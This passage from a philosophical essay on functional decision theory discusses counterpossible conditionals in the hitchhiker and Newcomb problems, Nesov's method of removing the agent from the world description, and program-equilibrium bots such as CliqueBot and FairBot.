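Only one of Fiona's two settings can be correct, and the other is mathematically impossible, like a false sum. FDT therefore needs an account of counterpossibles, which are conditionals whose "if" part could not have been true. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account the main drawback of FDT relative to causal decision theory. Pearl explained how to infer a causal graph from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for graphs that include mathematical dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

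They nevertheless regard the difficulty as technical, not philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what follows if the twin prime conjecture is false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. An FDT agent also needs to answer only a narrow range of questions, such as how a prediction would change if its algorithm had a different output. *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, a speculative proposal on a personal website, similarly suggests that FDT's scope may be narrow enough for a solution to work.

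The comparison with mathematicians fits an agent that doesn't yet know what it will do. Someone who wonders whether the twin prime conjecture is true can treat both answers as open. But Fiona is almost certain that she takes one box, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that this doesn't disturb her reasoning. She is more like someone who knows that Fermat's last theorem is true and asks how elliptic curves would behave if it were false, a comparison they also make.

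They consider a variant of FDT that might avoid the problem, in which the agent asks what would happen if it used different decision functions and then imitates the best one. They reject this variant because the predictor predicts the function the agent actually uses. For the prediction to match the act, the agent would have to imagine every predictor of its actual function expecting the behaviour of another function, which is again a counterpossible.

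Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that causal decision theory has the same problem, because a deterministic agent can take only one act, so anyone who compares two acts must imagine something that cannot happen. Schwarz replies that when he considers what would happen if you took one box, he imagines a scenario in which your decision function outputs one-boxing, which is possible. He means whatever function you would have in that scenario, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares mean the function you have now.

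### If every counterpossible is true

Philosophers disagree about whether any counterpossibles are false. Two of them, about the hitchhiker who runs d and a perfect driver, show what is at stake:

- *Left*: If d(2) had been "Don't Pay", the driver would have left him in the desert.
- *Taken*: If d(2) had been "Don't Pay", the driver would have taken him to town.

An FDT agent needs *Left* to be true and *Taken* to be false. Otherwise, his reasoning doesn't show that he would lose the lift by refusing.

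Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the standard account of counterfactuals. On this account, a counterfactual is true if its "then" part is true in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which its "if" part is true. If the "if" part is true in no possible world, no world could make the counterfactual false, so it is true.

Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, argues that this result is not a quirk of the standard account. Write |A| for the set of possible worlds where A is true, and A > B for "if A were true, B would be true". The truth of the conditional should depend only on where A is true and on where A and B are true together:

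$$|A > B| = g\big(|A|,\ |A|\cap|B|\big).$$

If A is impossible, both sets are empty whatever B is, so all conditionals that begin with an impossible A are true in the same worlds. One of these, "if A were true, A would be true", is trivially true in every world, so all of them are.

He also gives a shorter argument. If A could not be true without B, then B would be true if A were. An impossible A could not be true at all, so it could not be true without B, whatever B is.

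The usual objection is that some counterpossibles seem plainly false. Squaring the circle with ruler and compass is impossible, but if Thomas Hobbes had secretly done it, sick children in the mountains of South America would surely not have cared. On Williamson's view, it is true that they would have cared if Hobbes had done it, and also true that they wouldn't have. He thinks we find this hard to accept because we judge conditionals by a heuristic that is sometimes unreliable.

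Mathematical practice gives him some support. Schwarz points to the proof that there is no largest prime. If there were one, multiplying all the primes together and adding 1 would lead to a prime larger than the largest. Mathematicians accept whatever they can derive from the supposition, including an explicit contradiction. If FDT uses this kind of supposition, Schwarz says, it is doomed, because everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, claim that such proofs count against the view that all counterpossibles are true, since on that view nobody can distinguish a serious hypothesis from an absurd one.

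On Williamson's account, *Left* and *Taken* are both true, and so is the claim that the hitchhiker would have ended up with a billion. Refusing therefore has every payoff, so it can't be ranked against other options. Spurious proofs cause the same problem for an agent that reasons with classical if-then statements.

Williamson insists that counterpossibles can still be informative. Someone unsure whether Plato and Socrates were the same man might hear from a trusted friend that if they had been, 2 + 2 would have been 5, and infer that they were different people. Similarly, the hitchhiker could learn from "if d(2) were 'Don't Pay', 2 would be odd" that he is going to pay, but this wouldn't give him a reason to pay.

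Advocates of FDT could accept all this as an account of the English word "would" but say that they need something else. Yudkowsky and Soares compare their agent's hypothetical scenarios to notes on scratch paper, which the agent uses to choose and then discards. They do not claim that the scenarios are real possible worlds. This is a reasonable defence, but it means that FDT needs its own rules for constructing these scenarios.

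### Giving up explosion

One way to limit what follows from a false supposition is to use a paraconsistent logic, which rejects the principle of explosion. In such a logic, a hitchhiker can suppose that d(2) is "Don't Pay" while remembering that 2 is even, and he cannot derive that he would have a billion.

He may still derive too much. Suppose his logic keeps modus ponens, the rule that "if p, then q" and p together imply q. By the driver's rule, the supposed output implies that she leaves him in the desert. But he also remembers that 2 is even and that d returns "Pay" for even numbers, which implies that she takes him to town. He therefore concludes both. The contradiction doesn't affect his conclusions about unrelated matters, but it does affect the one he wanted to know about. To get *Left* without *Taken*, he has to stop using the actual output, and rejecting explosion does not by itself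 require that.

Leong objects that not every agent can reason about paraconsistent situations. This is a strong objection to using a paraconsistent logic to define predictions, because the driver has to predict hitchhikers who have never heard of such a logic. It is a weaker objection to using one in FDT, where a theorist can specify an agent that can reason this way.

Leong also expected several paraconsistent approaches and asked how anyone could justify a particular one. He was right that there are several, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* describes a "huge divergence" among them. They agree only in rejecting explosion, and many even keep the law that no statement is both true and false.

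Priest offers a possible answer in *Logical Theory-Choice*. He holds that choosing a logic is a special case of choosing a theory, and he applies this to the dispute over counterfactuals whose "if" part is impossible. If he is right, the choice need not be arbitrary. But one test of a logic would presumably be whether it gives the right results for conditionals such as *Left* and *Taken*, so we would need grounds for judging those conditionals before choosing the logic.

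### Worlds where arithmetic is different

In 1997, Daniel Nolan proposed keeping Lewis's method of comparing worlds and adding impossible worlds to the possible ones. A counterpossible is then true if its "then" part is true in the impossible worlds most similar to ours where its "if" part is true. Nolan also introduced the Strangeness of Impossibility Condition, which says that every possible world is more similar to ours than any impossible world. Adding impossible worlds therefore does not change which ordinary counterfactuals are true.

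The Hobbes examples now have the truth values most people expect. In the impossible worlds most like ours where he secretly squares the circle, the children are still sick and know nothing about it.

The hitchhiker's case is harder. In some impossible worlds where d(2) is "Don't Pay", the driver correctly predicts this and leaves the hitchhiker behind. In others, everything up to his arrival in town is as it actually was, so she has taken him and her prediction was wrong. *Left* is true if similarity depends mainly on keeping the driver a perfect predictor, and *Taken* is true if it depends mainly on keeping the past the same. Impossible worlds allow a counterpossible to be false, but the similarity ordering determines which one is false. Causal and functional decision theorists already disagree about whether to hold the past fixed, so they could disagree about the ordering too.

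Huang and Wen argue that treating all impossibilities alike sacrifices too much logic. They divide worlds into logic-normal worlds, which obey classical logic, and anti-logical worlds, where any combination of sentences can be true. The claim that gold has atomic number 50 contradicts the nature of gold but not classical logic, so it can be true in a logic-normal world, where we can still reason as usual and conclude that gold would be a metal. A statement of the form "P and not P" can be true only in an anti-logical world. In the stronger of their two systems, there is always at least one world in which to evaluate a conditional, so no conditional is true merely because there are no such worlds.

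Their language does not analyse the internal structure of simple sentences, so it allows a logic-normal world where "d(2) = Don't Pay" is true. This suits the hitchhiker, who wants to keep reasoning normally about the driver. But if that world obeys classical logic, it cannot also contain all the facts that imply d(2) = Pay. Either 2 is not an even number in that world, or d does not return "Pay" for even numbers, or some step between these facts and the output fails, and classical logic does not determine which.

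### Graphs with mathematical facts in them

Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024) lists another group of accounts, which extend causal graphs to include facts that could not have been otherwise. One is by Baron, Colyvan and Ripley, who use it to study mathematical explanation. FDT's rule also uses a graph of this kind.

In the hitchhiker's graph, an arrow runs from "2 is even" to d(2), another from d(2) to the driver's prediction, and others from the prediction to the hitchhiker's location and payoff. Setting d(2) to "Don't Pay" cuts the arrow into d(2). The number 2 is still even, but d(2) no longer depends on this fact in the graph, so no contradiction appears. The prediction changes to "Don't Pay", and the driver leaves the hitchhiker in the desert. *Left* is true and *Taken* is false, as FDT requires.

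Leong's definition justifies the arrow from d(2) to the prediction. The driver predicts the output for the town input, so her prediction depends on that output. Other arrows lack this justification. Schwarz asks what happens to the function's outputs in other problems when we suppose a different output in this one. Suppose the hitchhiker will later receive the number 4 in an unrelated problem. If the graph has separate variables for d(2) and d(4), changing one doesn't change the other. If it has a single variable for the rule "return 'Pay' for even numbers", changing the rule changes both. The hitchhiker might then refuse to pay the driver because refusing would be useful in the later problem. Schwarz warns that FDT could recommend acts for reasons like this.

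Yudkowsky and Soares use separate variables for "full" and "empty" in the transparent Newcomb problem, so their graph avoids this result. But Schwarz adds that suppositions of this type are poorly understood even when what they suppose is possible. Theorists know fairly well how to suppose that a particular event had gone differently at a particular time, but a function's output has no time or place.

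The philosopher Maciej Sendłak has recently tried to treat possible and impossible suppositions in the same way. According to Serwis Naukowy UW, the University of Warsaw's science site, he assesses both kinds of counterfactual by looking at how our beliefs depend on one another. To use this method, an FDT agent would still need to know which beliefs depend on the output of d.

### Which function is "the agent's algorithm"?

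Kocurek argues that most agents can use FDT without counterpossibles. He is himself a causal decision theorist, but he grants FDT's verdicts for the sake of argument. He writes the theory without a graph:

$$\mathrm{FDT}(\Delta,a)=\sum_{s} P\big(s \,\|\, \delta \text{ recommends } a\big)\,V(a,s).$$

Δ is the decision situation, made up of the agent's probabilities, options and values. The function δ is the agent's decision algorithm, which gives each option a value and outputs the option with the highest value. V(a, s) is the value of doing a in state s, and P(s ‖ A) is the probability that s would be true if A were true. Causal decision theory uses the same sum, but takes A to be the proposition that the agent does a.

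The supposition that δ recommends a can mean two things. On the de dicto reading, "the agent's algorithm" means whichever algorithm the agent uses, and a different agent, or the same one with a different upbringing, could have used one that recommends something else. On the de re reading, it means the particular function the agent actually uses, whose outputs could not have been different. Similarly, if the winning number in a lottery is 37, the winning number could have been even, because the draw could have gone differently, but 37 could not have been even. FDT needs counterpossibles only on the de re reading.

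Yudkowsky and Soares use the de re reading. Schwarz had already wondered why, and suggested that the agent suppose only that it is the kind of agent who chooses a in the present problem, which is an ordinary possibility. Kocurek thinks that the de dicto reading is arguably enough for the verdicts that FDT's advocates want. On that reading, FDT still recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, smoking in the smoking lesion problem, and staying put in Death in Damascus. In that last problem, Death will come to wherever he has predicted a man will be, and fleeing to Aleppo would only deprive the man of a quiet last evening.

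The hitchhiker's decision becomes simple on this reading. If his algorithm, whichever it was, had returned "Don't Pay" for the town input, the driver would have found out and left him. Hitchhikers with such algorithms are possible, and Leong's definition covers them, so the supposition involves no false arithmetic.

Kocurek adds that the de dicto reading suits people better, since few of us know what algorithm we use, if any. An agent who is uncertain about this has to account for that when calculating expected utility. Supposing that one particular function had different outputs is relevant only if the agent is certain that this function represents its decision-making.

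He states the required certainty as a condition called Counterfactual Robustness. Let δ̂ stand for whichever algorithm the agent uses in a given world, and let δ stand for the one it actually uses. The condition is

$$P\big(\hat\delta=\delta \,\|\, \hat\delta \text{ recommends } a\big)=P\big(\hat\delta=\delta \,\|\, \delta \text{ recommends } a\big)=1.$$

This condition means that the agent is certain it would still be using δ if its algorithm had recommended a, and also if δ had recommended a. The two readings then give the same results. If the agent's algorithm, whichever it is, is supposed to recommend a, then by the condition the agent is certain that this algorithm is δ, and so that δ recommends a. The reverse also holds. Since each supposition makes the other certain, anything else is equally probable under both. This last step relies on modest assumptions about supposition, such as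 that a supposition is certain once the agent has made it.

Counterfactual Robustness conflicts with Nolan's Strangeness of Impossibility Condition. In some possible worlds, the agent uses another algorithm that recommends a. By Nolan's condition, these worlds are more similar to ours than any impossible world where δ itself recommends a. An agent that satisfies Counterfactual Robustness ignores these possible worlds and considers the impossible ones instead.

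Kocurek allows that a few people might satisfy this condition. Someone might discover their algorithm through years of therapy or invasive brain scans, and a decision theorist might be so convinced of a theory that she is certain she would do whatever it recommended. The condition is more plausible for artificial agents, which may have access to their own source code, and FDT's advocates developed the theory with such agents in mind. They also tend to discuss what FDT itself recommends, as though the agent knew that its algorithm was FDT.

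A program that has read its own source code can still suppose that its programmer had written a different program, which is possible. Counterpossibles become unavoidable only if the program is also certain that its code would have been the same whatever its output.

The de dicto reading may also fail to give a verdict that FDT's advocates want. Suppose that the identical programs in the prisoner's dilemma arose independently on opposite sides of the universe. If one of them had been a different program that defected, the other would presumably still have cooperated, since nothing connects their histories. On the de dicto reading, each program should therefore expect 3, the lone defector's payoff, from defecting and only 2 from cooperating. To reach FDT's recommendation to cooperate, it has to suppose that the function they share had a different output, which is a counterpossible.

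### Probabilities under an impossible supposition

Schwarz raises a further problem for agents that do need counterpossibles. An agent that supposes a different output for d(2) presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, since otherwise it could hardly calculate anything. But arithmetic implies that d(2) = Pay, so the agent is certain of both the axioms and a claim that they refute. A classical probability function gives probability 1 to anything that follows from claims with probability 1, so the agent's revised beliefs are not a probability function.

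The result matters because Yudkowsky and Soares say that a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce applies to FDT. The theorem shows that agents whose preferences meet certain conditions act as if they maximise expected utility, but it assumes that suppositions preserve the laws of probability.

Kocurek illustrates the worry with an explicit contradiction. If an agent supposes "A and not A", this sentence has probability 1. A conjunction is never more probable than either of its parts, so A and "not A" each have probability 1. But the probability of "not A" is supposed to be 1 minus the probability of A, so it should be 0.

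He answers that this argument uses "not" in two senses. Theorists use their own classical "not" when they state the laws of probability, but when they describe the beliefs of an agent with unusual logical views, they often mean the agent's own "not". For example, intuitionist logicians do not accept every statement of the form "A or not A", so an intuitionist may be less than certain of such a statement as intuitionists understand it. The theorist can still give the corresponding classical statement probability 1.

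Kocurek therefore proposes separate symbols. He writes ∧ and ¬ for the agent's "and" and "not", and ∩ and − for the theorist's. If P* is the agent's probability function after supposing a contradiction, then

$$P^*(A \wedge \neg A)=1 \quad\text{and}\quad P^*(A \cap -A)=0.$$

Both can hold, because the first describes a sentence that the agent accepts, while the second means that A is never both accepted and not accepted in the same world. The agent's beliefs do not violate the laws of probability, which govern the theorist's symbols.

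This is enough for calculating expected utility. Suppose that a driver is right 99% of the time and that the hitchhiker supposes d(2) is "Don't Pay". He gives a total probability of 0.99 to impossible worlds where she leaves him and 0.01 to impossible worlds where she takes him. With Leong's utilities, refusing is worth

$$0.99(-1{,}000{,}000)+0.01(0)=-990{,}000.$$

The sum works because each world has one payoff. In a world where the hitchhiker both is and is not in town, the utility could be 0 or −1,000,000. The answer to Schwarz therefore removes the formal obstacle but still limits the agent to worlds where any contradiction in arithmetic does not affect the payoffs.

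### Changing what the words mean

The distinction between the agent's words and the theorist's suggests another account of counterpossibles, which Kocurek and Ethan Jerzak published in 2021. On their view, supposing an impossibility amounts to reinterpreting the words that express it, so the account doesn't need impossible worlds. To evaluate the conditional, we choose pairs of an interpretation and a possible world that make the "if" part true, and check whether they also make the "then" part true.

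In the hitchhiker's case, suppose "d" names the function that returns "Don't Pay" for even numbers. Then "d(2) = Don't Pay" is true and 2 is still even. Whether the driver takes him depends on the world in the pair. If he runs the function that "d" now names, the driver leaves him, so *Left* is true. If we change only what "d" names and keep the world the same, he still runs the old function and the driver takes him, so *Taken* is true. FDT therefore needs pairs where the function he runs changes along with what "d" names.

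In this case the reinterpretation closely resembles the de dicto supposition that he had a different algorithm. The two differ for the identical programs on opposite sides of the universe. We can choose a pair in which both programs run whatever function "d" names. When we reinterpret "d" as a function that defects, both programs defect and each gets 1, so cooperating is better. This gives FDT's verdict even though the programs have no common history, but only because we chose a pair that keeps the programs the same.

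Kocurek and Jerzak show that their approach produces the same logic as impossible worlds for simple languages with counterfactuals, although the logics differ for richer languages. Kocurek thinks an advantage of reinterpretation is that it explains how anyone could know a counterpossible, since people can consider what their words might have meant and reason from there. He accepts that this is not a complete theory, because agents consider only a few reasonable interpretations out of a vast number of possible ones, and which ones are reasonable depends on the context.

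He also doubts that a single similarity ordering or graph will work for every case. Theorists might develop separate ones for particular applications, or artificial agents might learn from experience which ones bring the most utility in typical problems. These agents would also have to learn from the payoffs of agents that respond differently, since a hitchhiker who always pays never finds out from his own journeys what happens to those who refuse.

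## Which programs count as the same agent

A hitchhiker whose program returns "Pay" has to suppose something mathematically false to ask what would follow if d(2) were "Don't Pay". Nesov's method avoids this by removing the program from the description of the world before trying any alternatives. He explained the method to Leong in the comments on *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, and it develops ideas from his earlier post *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010).

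### Taking the agent out

The agent first searches the description of the world for every instance of itself, including any inside a predictor, and removes them all. This leaves a world with holes, which Nesov calls a dependence because it shows how everything else depends on what fills them. The agent then fills the holes with each action it could take and compares the results.

The hitchhiker's response in town occurs twice in his story, once as the driver's prediction p and once as his own act a. His utility is

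$$U(p,a)=\begin{cases}-1{,}000{,}000 & \text{if } p=\text{Don't Pay}\\ -50 & \text{if } p=\text{Pay and } a=\text{Pay}\\ 0 & \text{if } p=\text{Pay and } a=\text{Don't Pay.}\end{cases}$$

With a perfect driver, both p and a are d(2), so the world is U(d(2), d(2)). The first step replaces both copies of d(2) with a variable x, giving U(x, x). Setting x to "Pay" gives −50, and setting it to "Don't Pay" gives −1,000,000. The outcome worth 0 never comes up, because it requires the two arguments of U to differ.

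The original contradiction came from combining the fact that the hitchhiker never pays with a story in which he does. The first step removes that fact from the description. As Nesov puts it, the filled-in world contains an action where it used to contain an agent, so the action has nothing to contradict. A hitchhiker who never pays can therefore try "Pay" without contradiction, just as anyone else can. When he tries "Don't Pay", he is in the desert, because his location now follows from what he put in the holes.

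Leong's world models leave less open than Nesov's. Leong's model of the town leaves the hitchhiker's decision open but fixes the driver's prediction at "Pay", so adding a hitchhiker who never pays produces a contradiction. Nesov leaves the prediction open as well.

If the agent receives inputs, a whole policy goes into the holes. In the transparent Newcomb problem, filling both holes with the same policy gives the payoffs that updateless decision theory (UDT) assigns to the four policies.

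This method works only if its first step finds every instance of the agent. Suppose a hitchhiker who always pays recognizes the act as an instance of himself but misses the prediction. He then compares U(Pay, Pay) = −50 with U(Pay, Don't Pay) = 0, and keeping the money looks better. A never-payer who makes the same mistake gets −1,000,000 from both options and sees no reason to pay.

### Three standards of sameness

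In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Nesov gives a version of Newcomb's problem where an agent can easily overlook a program equivalent to its own. A short world program calls agent() to determine the payout and agent2() to fill box B. The two programs always have the same output, but their code need not be similar. An agent that looks only for its own code finds the call to agent() and misses the call to agent2(). Taking both boxes then seems to be worth $1,000 more, whatever is in box B, so the agent takes both. But agent2() has the same output, so box B is empty and the agent gets only $1,000.

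A third version of the problem passes the agent's action to the world program as an explicit parameter and leaves agent2() in the code. Nesov thinks this is worse, because it tempts people to assume the agent controls only the parameter. He wants the agent to work out every dependence from the code, even when the problem statement supplies one.

To do this, the agent needs a standard for recognising itself. In the table, the slip of paper has "No" written on it, and the agent faces a single question, which its program happens to answer "No".

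| Standard | Does agent2() count as the agent? | Does the slip count? | Can a program check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical source code | no | no | always |
| Same output on every input | yes | yes | not in general |
| Provably the same output on every input | yes, if there is a proof | yes, if there is a proof that the agent answers "No" | it can confirm a match, but may search forever if there is none |

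Dai used the second standard in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, where the agent's choice affects programs that run a subroutine S′ that is "logically equivalent" to the agent's own program S. This standard covers agent2() and a driver who makes her prediction with her own calculation.

No general method can check whether two programs meet this standard. For any computation C, we can write a program that runs C, ignores the result and then does whatever S does. This program matches S on every input if and only if C eventually stops. A general test for matching outputs could therefore determine whether any given computation stops, which Alan Turing proved no program can do. Leong's hitchhiker has only three inputs, so if his program always finishes, an onlooker can run it on each of them, but the hitchhiker can't wait to see his own output before deciding what it will be.

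The second standard can also be too strict, because the driver needs to match the hitchhiker on just one input. Dai also allows for an S′ that agrees with S only on some inputs.

### Two programs that read each other's code

Whether two programs count as the same has practical consequences in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where each program reads the other's code before acting. As before, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other program gets 0.

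Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) describes a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Later authors call it CliqueBot. If both players submit it, each gets 2. If one player submits anything else, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. The comparison is quick, requires no logic, and never leads CliqueBot to cooperate with a program that defects against it.

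But CliqueBot rejects programs that differ from it in ways that don't matter. J. V. Howard, who had the idea in 1988, noticed that adding a few spaces to the code was enough to cause a rejection, according to *Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011). Adding a comment has the same effect. Two players who write CliqueBot in different languages therefore get 1 each. They could add a list of acceptable texts, but then they would have to do all the reasoning beforehand.

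A program can instead run the other program and see what it does. If both programs do this, neither finishes, because each has to run the other running itself, and so on. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes a remedy in which each program sometimes acts without running the other. If each does so 1% of the time, the chain of programs running one another is about a hundred programs long on average.

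*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses proofs instead. Its FairBot cooperates if and only if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that the other program cooperates with it. When two FairBots play each other, each cooperates only if PA proves that the other does, so it isn't obvious what they do. Let the two have different code, and let A be "the first cooperates" and B be "the second cooperates".

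1. If A is provable, the second FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so B is true.
2. If B is provable, A is true for the same reason.
3. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable, so both are true.
4. PA can prove line 3 from the two programs' code.
5. By Löb's theorem, which turned a similar line into a spurious proof in the 5-and-10 problem, PA proves "A and B".

Both programs find their proofs and cooperate. The argument doesn't depend on how the programs are written, so FairBots written in different languages also cooperate. They can use different axioms too, as long as both sets support the argument. If PA proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

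FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues fix this fault in PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. When the other program is FairBot, this second proof needs stronger axioms than PA. PrudentBot must prove that FairBot finds no proof in PA that the always-defecting program cooperates, and PA cannot prove this about its own proofs.

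A FairBot that has to finish can search only for proofs up to some maximum length. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) analyses such programs. Levine reports that two copies cooperate if the limit is high enough, but lists how high it has to be as an open problem. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses a proof checker to work out what pairs of such programs do. For the pairs it leaves unsettled, the outcome depends on whether an agent can show, within its own limit, that a false sentence has no short proof.

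FairBot tests for a single fact about the other program's behaviour, not whether the two programs are the same. PrudentBot can pass this test even though it behaves differently from FairBot. A program in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) comes closer to testing whether the other program's choice depends on its own. It cooperates if it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, the other program will cooperate". But it can also prove this about a program that always cooperates, because a classical if-then statement is true whenever its "then" part is true.

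Programs that give the same output on every input can still receive different payoffs. Barasz and colleagues describe JustBot, which cooperates with a program if and only if PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot. FairBot cooperates under the same condition, so the two respond alike to every opponent. If the opponent cooperates only with FairBot's exact text, both bots cooperate with it, but it defects against JustBot, so FairBot gets 2 and JustBot gets 0. This opponent breaks the condition that programs with the same policy receive the same payoff. Against it, an agent would have to look for its exact code, not just for programs with matching outputs.

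### The slip of paper

A standard that counts agent2() as the same agent may also wrongly include other things. Nesov's example is a slip of paper with "No" written on it. The second standard treats an agent that outputs "No" as equal to the paper, since both yield "No". The agent therefore treats every "No" in the world as its own output, whoever said or wrote it. When it considers answering "Yes", it imagines all of them changing to "Yes". Nesov calls such connections spurious dependencies.

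An agent can choose badly if it counts everything that matches its output as an instance of itself. Suppose someone asks such an agent whether it would like $10. Last week a clerk who knew nothing about the agent's program wrote "No" on a slip to record that the agent does not owe a $1,000 fee. If the agent's output is "No", it counts both its answer and the slip as instances of itself. It calculates that "Yes" in both places would gain $10 and cost $1,000, while "No" in both would cost nothing, so it says "No". If its output had been "Yes", the slip would not have matched, and the agent would have compared $10 with nothing. So whichever answer the agent gives, its own calculation ranks that answer best. Similarly, the claim that kept the 5-and-10 agent from taking the $10 was true only because the agent didn't take it.

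Leong asked whether agents are equivalent only to programs that take the same action in every situation. Nesov replied that you can treat the agent's whole policy as its decision. The slip would then have to contain a table of responses, which makes accidental matches rarer but doesn't rule them out. With two inputs and two possible responses, there are only four tables, so a random one matches the agent's policy a quarter of the time.

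A stricter kind of equality doesn't help either. Nesov called two programs equivalent if you can turn one into the other by renaming variables and carrying out or reversing steps of computation. But carrying out the steps of the agent's program means running it, and the result is "No".

In practice, the agent may not notice the match. To identify itself with the slip, it would have to prove that its own output is "No", and an agent usually can't prove this before it decides. Nesov concedes that under certain circumstances the search won't find spurious dependencies, but he considers this protection "a bit flimsy". It depends on what the agent can't prove, and it doesn't protect an onlooker who knows the output.

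### Why the proof matters

Nesov concludes that equivalence is the wrong test for finding oneself in the world, or at least that how one proves it has to matter. He doesn't give a rule for telling good proofs from bad ones, but the examples suggest counting only matches that one can prove without finding out what the output is. To show that the clerk's slip matches the agent, one first works out that the agent says "No" and then reads the slip. To show that a driver's simulation matches the hitchhiker, one compares the two calculations step by step, without referring to the output. The same proof would work if the hitchhiker had a different program and the driver simulated that one instead.

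This would exclude the slip, but it may let in other coincidences. Suppose a hitchhiker's program returns "Pay" if the millionth digit of pi is odd, and a shop's lamp lights up in the same case. Someone who doesn't know the digit can still prove that the hitchhiker pays if and only if the lamp is lit. But it is far from clear that he should therefore count the lamp as an instance of himself and expect it to go out if he refuses.

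One could instead require the two programs to run the same algorithm, which is looser than requiring identical code and stricter than requiring identical output. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no precise relation captures this kind of sameness. For example, Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others can use either division or repeated subtraction. People can reasonably disagree about whether these are one algorithm or two, and the answer may depend on what they want the algorithm for. Blass and colleagues also connect very different algorithms through a series of changes so small that no single one seems to create a new algorithm.

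*When are two algorithms the same?* (2025) replaces the yes-or-no question of whether two programs are the same with a distance between programs that compute the same function. Such a measure might put the slip far from the agent, but it might also put a good predictor far away, since a driver can correctly predict what the hitchhiker will do through very different reasoning.

Predictors who make mistakes create a further difficulty. Nesov sees no special problem with a perfect predictor, because she is equivalent to the agent and is one more place where the agent finds itself. A driver who is right 99% of the time doesn't match the hitchhiker under any of the three standards. If she simulates him perfectly but misreads the result one time in a hundred, the simulation can still be a hole, and the misreading is part of the world around it. The case is harder if she errs because she reasons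 less well than he does, since her calculation may contain no part that matches his. This is why Nesov names overly weak predictors as a source of trouble.

### What costs the hitchhiker his lift?

Leong was not persuaded that removing the agent solved the problem. He agreed that choosing the best way to fill the holes gives the right answer, but he wanted to relate the holes to real people. Filling both holes with "Don't Pay" is meant to describe a hitchhiker who gets no lift, and Leong asked what property of the hitchhiker stops him from getting one.

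Leong considered several answers. It can't be what the man does in town, because he never gets there. One could alter the world by hand to put him in town and see what he does, but that situation is impossible for him, so his act there may have no connection with his acts in possible situations. Leong also rejected an appeal to paraconsistent reasoning, for the same reason as before. His own answer was the man's response to an input.

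Nesov replied that Leong had misunderstood the order of the steps. Leong had pictured a list of situations with a decision already attached to each, including decisions that are incoherent for some agents. Nesov's method searches the description for instances of the agent before assigning any decision. The description does determine what the agent will decide, but the search doesn't use that. Once the instances are removed, the description no longer contains a decision, so any action can be put in their place.

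This answers the charge that the method relies on contradictory situations, but it doesn't identify the property Leong asked for. Nesov requires that putting the agent's program back into the holes gives a world equivalent to the original. For a hitchhiker who never pays, the hole in the driver's calculation must then produce "Don't Pay", and his program can produce this only if it receives an input there, namely the one that represents being in town. So the property that makes the driver refuse him a lift is his program's response to that input, as in Leong's definition. The search also needs this definition, because nobody can recognise the hitchhiker in the driver's calculation without knowing what she calculates about him.

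If the driver only counts the lines of the passenger's program, her calculation contains no response by the passenger that we could remove. The only blank to fill in is his act in town, and filling it with "Pay" or "Don't Pay" doesn't affect whether he gets there.
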